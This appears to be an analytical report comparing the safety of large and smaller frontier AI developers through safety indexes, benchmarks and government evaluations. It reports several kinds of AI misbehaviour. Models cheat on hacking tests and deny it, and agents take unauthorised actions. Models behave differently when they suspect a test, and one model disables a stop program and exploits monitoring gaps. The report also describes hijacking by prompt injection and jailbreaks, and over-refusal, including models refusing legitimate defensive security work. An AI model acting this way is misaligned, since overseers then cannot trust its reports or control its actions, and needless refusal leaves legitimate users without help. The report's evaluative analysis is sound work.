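Models from large companies also often cheat on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models UK AISI tested on such tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a larger study in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles. All but one model cheated. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, often by looking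 up a published solution. Explicitly banning cheating reduced it a lot but didn't end it.

These rates are much higher than Gray Swan's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because the tasks differ. A hacking puzzle has a single secret answer that may already be on the internet, and the test rewards a model for getting past obstacles. Leading models have also misbehaved outside puzzles. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

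### Four benchmarks in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers results from four sets of safety tests, which it collected in May 2026:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of matters such as social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.
- AIR-Bench, also on a Stanford leaderboard, consists of 5,694 requests that break company policies or government rules. The score is the share that a model refuses.
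- TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, averages six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure and whether it refuses dangerous questions about viruses. Lower numbers are better.

Meta's Muse Spark had no result on any of them.

| Developer and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
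|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

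Mistral came last on all four. It refused only 40% of the AIR-Bench requests, and 21% of those about cyberattacks and other operational risks. DeepSeek and Z.ai did much better. They matched Google on TrustLLM, and Z.ai had the highest AIR-Bench score. On the Center for AI Safety's tests, DeepSeek and Z.ai averaged 57.4, almost the same as Google and Alibaba at 57.0.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that Mistral and DeepSeek both performed significantly worse than the other companies. That is clearly true of Mistral, but the evidence against DeepSeek is weaker than the HELM Safety column suggests, because the averages don't all include the same tests. Google's model scored zero on BBQ, the test of social bias, but its average excludes that score. Mistral's average includes its BBQ score of 0.14. If Google's zero were included, its average would fall to 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67.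 If BBQ were excluded for every company, DeepSeek would average about 0.89, Google 0.87, Mistral 0.81 and Z.ai 0.77.

BBQ is a multiple-choice test with three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33. Answers must match exactly to count as correct, so scores as low as 0 and 0.14 probably mean that the models answered in the wrong format. Google's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 also looks wrong, because it is lower than the model's score in each of the four categories it averages.

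HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, is the only one of the five HELM tests on which all three smaller developers trail every other company. Z.ai scored 0.80, DeepSeek 0.68 and Mistral 0.47, while the others ranged from 0.87 for Google to 0.99 for OpenAI and Alibaba. Alibaba's result shows that a Chinese company can match the American leaders on this test. But comparing Alibaba with the smaller developers doesn't isolate the effect of size, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models, while Alibaba keeps those of its Max models private and releases only less capable Qwen models.

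Alibaba's score from the Center for AI Safety also needs an adjustment because it includes no result for Agent Red Teaming, a test of agents under attack on which most companies did badly. On the other five tests, where lower scores are better, Z.ai averages 50.3, DeepSeek 54.1 and Alibaba 56.3.

The large companies also disagree on what to refuse. On the dangerous virology questions, where a score of 100 means that a model refused nothing, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 84.0. Google's and Alibaba's models both scored 99.5, almost as bad as DeepSeek's and Mistral's at 100.

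### Hijacking and jailbreaks

The evidence that smaller developers lag is more consistent for agents under attack. In a hijacking attack, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then send the user's private data to the attacker or run malicious code, according to NIST.

Gray Swan measured the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. It was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, each would succeed about 7% of the time against Kimi and 0.16% of the time against Argon. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, even though Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world.

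Agent Red Teaming gives a similar ranking for older models. The scores (lower is better) were 41.5 for OpenAI, 44.5 for Anthropic, 68.0 for Google, 75.8 for Z.ai, 90.1 for xAI and 90.9 for both DeepSeek and Mistral.

CAISI had found the same weakness in DeepSeek's models in 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI compared three of them (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio doesn't show how often this happened, since rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 84% and 7%.

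CAISI also tried a common jailbreak on openly malicious requests. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, which don't exactly match CAISI's figures but show a similarly large gap.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about small developers. CAISI chose its American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that also did best in Gray Swan's cheating test. It included nothing from Google, Meta or xAI, so the results don't show how far DeepSeek was behind large companies in general. OpenAI and Anthropic had also worked with CAISI for a year by then, and may have fixed problems its testers look for.

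Some of the evaluation had little to do with safety. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes that CAISI also measured cost and how often the models echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V3.1 with that of a smaller American model, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says that CAISI's report acknowledged the limits of that comparison. The hijacking and jailbreak results are harder to dismiss as a US agency's bias against a Chinese product, because a later DeepSeek model's results on HarmBench and Agent Red Teaming, which are not CAISI's tests, point the same way.

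CAISI's 2026 evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 used a demanding hijacking test. According to NIST, the test covered 31 publicly known attacks, four malicious tasks and three routes: emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and each combination of task and route, the testers found the most effective attack on one set of examples, then measured its success on another. Each model therefore faced the attack that had worked best against it, as it would with a determined attacker. A single fixed attack could have made a model look safe by luck. Z.ai had published no agent security results of its own.

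CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A high score means more skill and therefore more potential danger, but it does not measure how readily the model refuses requests or how easily someone can hijack it.

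### When a good score misleads

A weak model can look safe because it lacks the skill to do harm. When CAISI searched the records of 40 hacking tasks for solutions that models had found online, it caught GPT-5 three times and OpenAI's o3 once, but never DeepSeek's R1 models or Alibaba's QwQ, NIST reported. Finding and using a published solution takes some ability, so weakness might partly explain why the DeepSeek and Alibaba models weren't caught. It can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's Opus 4, a capable model, wasn't caught either. A weak model can also look more dangerous than it is in jailbreak tests, because it may agree to help with an attack but give useless advice.

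An open-weight developer can deliberately limit a model's skill as a safeguard. Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This makes sense for a model that its developer can't monitor after release, although users could presumably restore some of the lost ability through further training. A refusal benchmark wouldn't measure this safeguard.

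Refusing too much can also raise a score. Models ought to refuse every AIR-Bench request, so a model that refused everything would get full marks despite being useless. XSTest, another part of HELM Safety, checks for this by including harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench but only 0.46 on XSTest, where Mistral scored 0.94. The most likely explanation is that GLM refuses many harmless requests. However, GLM also had the lowest score, 0.81, on a HELM test made up of plainly harmful requests, which doesn't fit that explanation because a model that refuses too readily should do well on such a test.

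Filters may also skew the comparison between DeepSeek and American models. A company that hosts its model can add software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, but a downloaded model comes without these filters. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights. This is unlikely to be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so CAISI probably compared DeepSeek models without filters to American products that had some of their developers' protections. This is a fair test of what an attacker can do with a downloaded model, but it may understate the safety of DeepSeek's own app. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a more informative comparison because its weights are also public. If CAISI included gpt-oss in the jailbreak test, TechRepublic's range implies that the model complied with at most 12% of the requests, and a lack of filters would not explain DeepSeek's result.

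Even a good score for a downloadable model applies only to the version its developer released. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the published weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 or Mistral Large 3, so anyone with the skill and computing power can train out the refusals, which removes the need for a jailbreak.

A test may also not use a company's best or newest model. The benchmarks in the index used a Mistral model from December 2025, several months older than GPT-5.5. A small developer that releases a major model once a year will often face this disadvantage, though its customers are using the older model until the next release. Large companies have so many models that one result can't represent them all, as the cheating scores of Google's models show.

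Models often notice that they are in a test. 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced suspicion of being tested in 41.1% of the samples that Apollo Research examined, up from 27.7% for its predecessor. For DeepSeek, the rate was 77% to 95% in tests with an obvious safety conflict and 25% to 67% when the testers disguised the task as ordinary work. The tests differed, so we can't use these rates to compare how often the two companies' models suspect a test. But because both companies' models notice tests, either company's might behave worse with real users than their scores suggest.

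### DeepSeek's newer models

CAISI's figures for DeepSeek are more than a year old. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. But the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it and exploit blind spots in its monitoring, and on long tasks it could obey deceptive instructions.

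A month later, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI tested V4 Pro, including whether it could escape human control. DeepSeek paid for the test. In *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, Stan (2026) reports that the model improved on earlier ones but that users can still bypass its safeguards. The version's name, V4 Pro 0813, suggests August 13, so the report probably came out about three months after the model. It is therefore weak evidence of testing before release.

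Concordia AI's terms with DeepSeek gave it more freedom to publish than OpenAI gives its outside testers. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the testers designed, ran and interpreted all the tests themselves, their fee didn't depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings.

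## The size of the gap and the companies left out

The AI Safety Index combines its evidence on each company into one overall score, which can be compared with the company's size. The Future of Life Institute calculates the score by averaging grades from seven outside experts on the American college scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The table shows the July 2026 scores and which companies answered the institute's survey about their safety practices.

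| Company | Score | Grade | Home country | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | US | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | US | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | US-owned | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | US | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | China | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | China | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | US | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | China | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | France | No |

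### Three ways to divide nine companies

The size of the gap depends mostly on which group we put Anthropic and OpenAI in. The last column of the table below gives the chance that the smaller group would rank this low or lower if size made no difference.

| Companies counted as large | Their average | Average of the rest | Gap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 30 in 84 (36%) |
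| The same three, Anthropic and OpenAI | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 2 in 126 (1.6%) |
| The same five and xAI | 1.63 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 4 in 84 (4.8%) |

If Anthropic and OpenAI count as large, the gap between large and small companies is a little over one point, or about a full letter grade, whether or not xAI counts as large too. If only companies inside big technology groups count as large, there is hardly any gap. That division would have been natural in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI were still startups with modest sales. It makes little sense now, because it puts Anthropic, with about $17 billion of revenue in a single quarter, in the same class as Mistral.

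Anthropic and OpenAI account for about two fifths of the gap between the large companies and the smaller developers. If we leave them out and count xAI as large, the remaining large companies average 1.21 and the smaller developers 0.56, so the gap falls from 1.07 to 0.65. Anthropic also scored 1.79 points higher than Alibaba, another large company, which is a bigger difference than the gap between the two groups.

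Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed risk assessment, governance and preparation for existential risks, three of the index's six areas. Z.ai and DeepSeek did better on current harms, the area that includes the benchmark results. Z.ai got a C- there, the same as Alibaba and a full grade above Meta and DeepSeek, which both got a D-. Mistral failed that area too. The smaller developers' overall scores therefore depend more on what the reviewers could learn about the companies than on how their models behaved.

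### What the chances can and cannot show

To calculate the chances, we rank the companies from 1 to 9 and see where the smaller ones fall. In the second grouping, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral rank fifth, seventh, eighth and ninth. There are 126 ways to pick four places out of nine, and only the bottom four would be worse, so the chance of doing at least this badly by picking places at random is 2 in 126.

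In the third grouping, the smaller developers rank fifth, eighth and ninth, which adds up to 22. Four of the 84 possible sets of three places add up to 22 or more. In the first grouping, the three companies inside technology groups rank third, fourth and sixth, and 30 of the 84 sets would be at least as good. All three figures are one-sided, meaning that they count only rankings in which the smaller group does badly. Also counting equally uneven rankings in the other direction would double them, raising the third grouping's figure to 9.5%.

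The 1.6% chance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that every way of assigning the companies to the places is equally likely. That would be reasonable if the nine companies had been drawn at random from a long list of developers, but the institute picked them by hand, partly for their location. If we instead treat the nine as the entire frontier, there is no wider group to draw conclusions about, and the gap is simply the difference in their scores.

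The scores are not independent either. The same panel graded all nine companies, and the institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, almost word for word. Trying three groupings also makes it more likely that one will produce a small probability. The results are fragile too, because Z.ai finished only a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba, and if the two swapped places, the probability would halve in the second and third groupings. The figures describe how lopsided this ranking is, but they can't establish that size caused it.

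### Country and cooperation fit the scores as well

In the third grouping, all three small companies are Chinese or French, and five of the six large ones are American or American-owned. Dividing the nine companies by country gives almost the same result as dividing them by size. The five American or American-owned companies average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64, a gap of 1.15.

Comparing companies from the same country should help, but there are too few of them. Alibaba is very large and scored 0.87, while Z.ai and DeepSeek average 0.68, so the gap within China is only about 0.2 points. xAI is the only American company that might count as small. It scored 0.65, far below the average of 2.07 for the other four American companies, which would support an effect of size if xAI were small. But xAI belongs to SpaceX, so its low score is at least as much evidence about how the company is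 run as about the effect of size.

Cooperation with the institute fits the scores best. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places and average 1.83, while the four that didn't average 0.58. These averages are the same as in the second grouping because the only difference is that Z.ai and Alibaba swap groups.

Answering the survey could raise a company's score directly, because taking part is one of the index's 37 indicators. The answers also give reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have. For example, the Future of Life Institute praised Z.ai's incident response procedures, several of which Z.ai had described in its survey response. But companies with good practices also have more reason to answer, so we can't tell how much DeepSeek or Mistral would gain. Answering the survey's 35 questions would take either company very little effort.

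### How the raters choose companies

The institute chooses companies mainly by capability. For the 2026 index, it used the April 11 ranking from Arena, a website where people vote on which model's answer is better. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and keeps companies from the previous edition that still meet its other criteria.

These additional rules matter for the smaller developers. The institute kept DeepSeek, then outside the top ten, for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research, and DeepSeek released V4 shortly afterwards. Mistral had no grade in the previous edition and is the only company from the European Union, so it may have been included under the rule on continents. Without Mistral, the smaller developers would average 0.68 instead of 0.56, and the gap in the third grouping would fall to 0.96. Without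 DeepSeek as well, only Z.ai would remain, and it trails the large companies by 0.75.

SaferAI rates only companies with a published framework, however capable their models are. Because the index uses a different selection rule, no smaller developer appears on both scorecards. SaferAI rates Magic and Cohere, while the index rates Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. We therefore can't check whether a smaller developer that does badly on one would do better on the other. Five larger companies appear on both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

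Governments choose which models to test differently before and after release. CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with developers. After release, CAISI and UK AISI need no agreement, and several of the models they have tested are open-weight models from small Chinese developers.

UK AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that on 70 narrow tests of hacking skill, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier.

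The joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 doesn't fit neatly into either category. NIST gives the model's release date as July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. CAISI and UK AISI published their results on July 23, when the public could already use the model, but four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, a step nobody can reverse. Of the known government tests of small developers' models, this one comes closest to testing before release.

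### Moonshot, Cohere and the missing giants

Moonshot is the most important company missing from the index. NIST's CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, five months before the institute selected companies. The model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and Arena's voters may have preferred other models. But companies that used to lead and are still investing can also qualify under the institute's rules, and the institute doesn't explain why Moonshot didn't.

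Moonshot has come much closer to the frontier since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on a separate index from the company Artificial Analysis at its launch in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which both scored 53. An index that selected companies by capability in December would almost certainly include Moonshot.

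It is hard to guess how Moonshot would score. It had no published framework at the last count, and Gray Swan's attackers hijacked Kimi K3.1 Pro far more often than the leading closed models. But Moonshot limited the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material solved 90.5%, and the version Moonshot released solved 81%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Few open-weight developers have described a similar step, but the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

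Cohere's absence is easier to explain, since its models are not among the most capable. Unlike the three smaller developers in the index, it has published a framework. That might not help its score much, because the institute bases its questions about frameworks on SaferAI's criteria, and Cohere came last in SaferAI's ratings.

Even very good scores for the missing small companies wouldn't close the gap. If the institute added only Moonshot, the company would have to score 4.85 to raise the smaller developers' average to the large companies' 1.63, and the highest possible score is 4.3, for an A+. If it added both Moonshot and Cohere, each would need about 3.24, well above Anthropic's 2.66. If both matched Meta's 1.32, which is a more plausible good result, the smaller developers' average would rise from 0.56 to 0.86.

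The index also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which probably raises the large companies' average. Both scored 18% in SaferAI's ratings, while the four largest companies that appear on both scorecards average 27%. If Microsoft and Amazon each matched Alibaba's index score, the large companies' average would fall from 1.63 to 1.44. Together with the good result for Moonshot and Cohere, this would reduce the gap to 0.58, a little over half its present size.

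### Counting a missing framework as zero

SaferAI's ratings have a different problem, because a company can avoid a bad score by publishing nothing. Magic scored 11% and Cohere 8%, an average of 9.5%. Five other smaller developers (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral and Z.ai) made the same promise at Seoul but had published no framework when SaferAI scored the companies. If we count each of those five as zero, the average for all seven falls to 2.7%.

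A fair comparison has to treat large companies the same way. All six of the largest companies that signed the commitments published a framework, so their average of 24% doesn't change. A wider group also includes xAI, NVIDIA, Naver, IBM and Samsung, of which IBM and Samsung published no framework that METR counts. The table shows the results for both groups, including under the milder assumption that every missing framework would have scored the same as Cohere's.

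| Missing frameworks | Six largest companies | Eleven larger signatories | Seven smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 24.0% | 20.7% | 9.5% |
| Counted as zero | 24.0% | 16.9% | 2.7% |
| Counted as 8%, like Cohere's | 24.0% | 18.4% | 8.4% |

The smaller developers trail in every row, by 10 to 21 points. Leaving out the companies without frameworks makes the smaller developers look better than they are, but the choice of comparison group affects the gap about as much. When missing frameworks count as zero, for example, the gap is 21 points against the six largest companies and 14 against the wider group.

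Zero is a fair score for a company with no framework if the score is meant to measure public commitments. Under the scoring rules of Stelling and colleagues, such a company would get 0% on all 65 criteria. Zero is especially fair for MiniMax, Mistral and Z.ai, which promised to publish a framework and continued to build large models.

A score of zero is often a wrong estimate of what a company does in practice. Z.ai reported a written emergency plan and a live drill, and Mistral may have given a confidential framework to the EU's AI Office. Excluding Inflection and 01.AI, which had stopped competing to build the largest models, the smaller developers' average is 3.8%. Among the large companies, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document addresses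 severe risks as the commitments require, but a scorer would probably have given them a few points.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also gave some companies credit without a published framework. In the index's frameworks section, they gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- and failed DeepSeek and Mistral, although none of the four had published one. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflect China's regulations. That may explain why Z.ai and Alibaba passed, but DeepSeek works under the same regulations and failed.

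### Whom the selection rules help

| Choice by the rater | Who looks better as a result |
|---|---|
| SaferAI leaves out companies with no published framework | Smaller developers, since five of the seven that signed at Seoul drop out |
| The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon | Large companies, probably |
| The index reserves a place for Europe and kept DeepSeek | Large companies, since Mistral and DeepSeek have the two lowest scores |
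| The index leaves out Moonshot, Cohere and Magic | Unclear, because nobody knows how they would score |
| CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements | Large companies, since its announced partners include no smaller developer |
| CAISI and UK AISI test open-weight models after release | Large companies, since these tests seek out small developers with potentially dangerous models |

The raters also miss companies of every size that decline to be examined. Cohere and Microsoft, for instance, declined to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and got no score.

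Selecting companies by capability could also exaggerate the difference in safety between large and small companies in general, because a small company may have to neglect safety to get into the index. Suppose it takes 200 specialists to build a model good enough to qualify. One startup with 250 specialists puts 220 on capability and 30 on safety, while another of the same size puts 150 on capability and 100 on safety. The index would include only the first, and a reader would conclude that startups of this size have 30 people working on safety, when the average for the two is 65. A company with 2,000 specialists could put 500 on safety and still qualify easily.

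The index would also leave out a third startup that had 100 specialists, too few to build a leading model, and nobody working on safety. If most of the missing companies were like this one, the smaller developers in the index would instead look better on safety than small companies in general. The real companies left out include some of each kind. Magic and Cohere wrote frameworks but had no leading models, while Inflection and 01.AI had neither.

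Whether these omissions count as selection bias depends on the question. The index may be misleading about small AI companies in general, because capability was one of the criteria for inclusion. Most of the missing startups don't matter to a comparison of frontier companies, because they aren't at the frontier. Moonshot is an exception because it has a model about three months behind the best closed one, and so meets even a strict definition of a frontier developer. Any estimate of how smaller frontier developers compare with the largest companies is incomplete without it.

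## Whether small developers trail or work under different conditions

Small developers' low scores have several possible causes, which call for different remedies. A company that can't afford safety tests needs money or shared facilities, while one whose chief executive thinks the dangers are exaggerated could have both and still not run the tests. Most of these explanations predict something about other companies, so we can check them against the companies that don't fit the pattern.

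| Explanation | What we would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Small companies can't afford safety work | They take the cheap measures and skip the expensive ones, and richer companies do better |
| Their models are too weak to need it | Companies add safeguards as their models approach the frontier |
| They release weights or sell to businesses | Low marks for monitoring after release, but normal marks for testing before it |
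| Chinese companies follow Chinese rules | Good results on whatever those rules cover, and no similar problem outside China |
| Their leaders play down severe risks | Scores follow leaders' views and change when the leaders do |
| They do the work but don't publish it | Scores rise sharply once a company answers questions |

### Money and staff

Many safety tests cost about the same whoever runs them. Suppose a basic safety team and a round of tests for each release cost $10 million a year. At its sales pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend less than 0.02% of its revenue on them, while a startup with $100 million in sales would spend 10%. Paperwork also costs smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. In a policy playbook for the EU, Mistral complains that overlapping reporting duties place "a disproportionate burden on smaller actors".

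But small developers also skip measures that take little effort. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template that anyone may copy for free. It is available in English, French and Chinese, so Mistral and Z.ai could start from a version in their own language. METR also offers to talk to developers that are considering a framework, according to its *Published company policies*. Adopting the template still takes some work, since METR has not checked it for legal compliance and the company has to run the tests it promises. But with this help available, the effort of writing a framework is a poor reason for not having one.

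Rich companies also haven't run some of the most demanding tests. A human uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm, for example by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies in its index had run such a trial on its flagship model. Cost might explain why Mistral hasn't run one, but it is unlikely to explain why Google hasn't.

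xAI is the clearest case against the explanation. Despite SpaceX's money, it fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index. It also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. Anthropic is the opposite case. It published its first framework in September 2023, three years before the share sale in which it raised more than $81 billion, a figure given by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Anthropic is unusual, though, because people worried about AI risk founded it. Magic, which published a framework as a startup in 2024, is better evidence of what an ordinary small company can do.

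Mistral isn't short of investors either. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger than Existential* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, September 2026) says the company "brings in billions". But it has much less computing power than its rivals. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said it trained its newest model, Large 4, on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A company in that position has a reason to use any spare computing time for training. So a shortage of resources plausibly explains why small developers test less thoroughly than OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why several of them have published almost nothing about severe risks.

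### Distance from the frontier

A model that can't help anyone build a weapon needs fewer safeguards than one that can. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. It starts with inexpensive tests and adds stricter measures only when a model gets close to having dangerous abilities.

Under the template, a developer treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

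- It scores below a general capability threshold on ordinary benchmarks for question answering, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below "pre-hazard" thresholds on cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the thresholds blank and gives reference scores to help companies fill them in. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 57.4%. The developer should set its own threshold well below both. The developer publishes its scores with each release and uses earlier training runs to forecast how much more computing would push a model over a threshold. Every three to six months, it discusses the scores and forecasts with an outside auditor. This takes modest work because developers usually already run the general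 benchmarks to advertise their models.

The stricter measures take effect as soon as a model fails any of the conditions. The developer must then test whether the model can help with chemical or biological weapons, carry out advanced cyberattacks or automate AI research. Its testers must try as hard as an attacker who had stolen the weights. They repeat the tests at least every six months, and whenever a model uses four times as much effective computing (computing adjusted for better training methods) as the last one they tested.

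Before training a larger model, the developer must make a written case that the model won't pass a danger threshold without the matching safeguards, and an outside body must approve that case. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is good enough, it stops frontier development until it can. METR warns that even these measures may be too weak for the most advanced labs.

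The template would answer much of the complaint about cost, but the leading small developers' models are now too capable for its easier half. METR's example sets the general threshold below the best models of early 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model in December 2026, which puts it about two and a half years ahead of those early 2024 models. Mistral is further behind. Nolan reports that its Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. But Artificial Analysis rated even the preview version of Large 4 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which is much newer than the early 2024 models.

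A developer could instead define "pre-frontier" as a year behind the leaders. The threshold would then rise with every new model, even though power grids and human bodies would be no harder to attack.

One advantage of being behind is that others have already tested models of similar ability. Under METR's template, a developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing it with one already evaluated. This saves a follower money when the earlier results were reassuring, but they aren't always. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that companies have judged some models too powerful to release without tight restrictions. A developer that reaches the same level a few months later and publishes the weights can't impose such restrictions.

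The order in which companies wrote frameworks also counts against the explanation. Magic and Cohere published theirs without having leading models, but Moonshot, the closest to the frontier, had none at the last count. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American labs' lead was "not extremely large" and that he expected Mistral's next generation to narrow it a lot, according to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026).

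### Open weights and business customers

Mistral presents open weights as protection against the kind of ban that the American government imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Stock told Nolan that businesses in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry about losing access, and that once a model's weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". This benefits a bank that depends on the model, but it also means that Mistral can't cut off a criminal. A low mark for monitoring or withdrawal therefore reflects the choice to release the weights, and more staff would not change it.

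Stock also argues that defenders against cyberattacks need open models, and he has a good example. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable to respond, the models refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. The team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

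A benchmark that rewards refusals would not measure the harm that refusing did here. But a model that helps defenders so readily may also help intruders. A closed developer can give verified defenders a less restricted version, and METR's template lists limited release to verified users as an option for models with dangerous hacking skills. A developer that publishes its weights cannot limit who gets them.

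The decision to publish weights explains much less about what a company does before release, since a company can publish both open-weight models and a safety framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes "a growing ecosystem of open models" alongside its rules for frontier AI. Nvidia also releases open-weight models and has published a framework.

Mistral previewed Large 4 on October 6 and released the weights 23 days later. Until then, it could still have held the model back. Mistral says in its release announcement that it worked with cybersecurity companies during this period to test how well the model reproduces and fixes software flaws. The American consultancy Booz Allen found that the model detected flaws about as well as other frontier models. This ability can help defenders, but attackers look for flaws too, so it is also a reason to test how much the model could help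 them.

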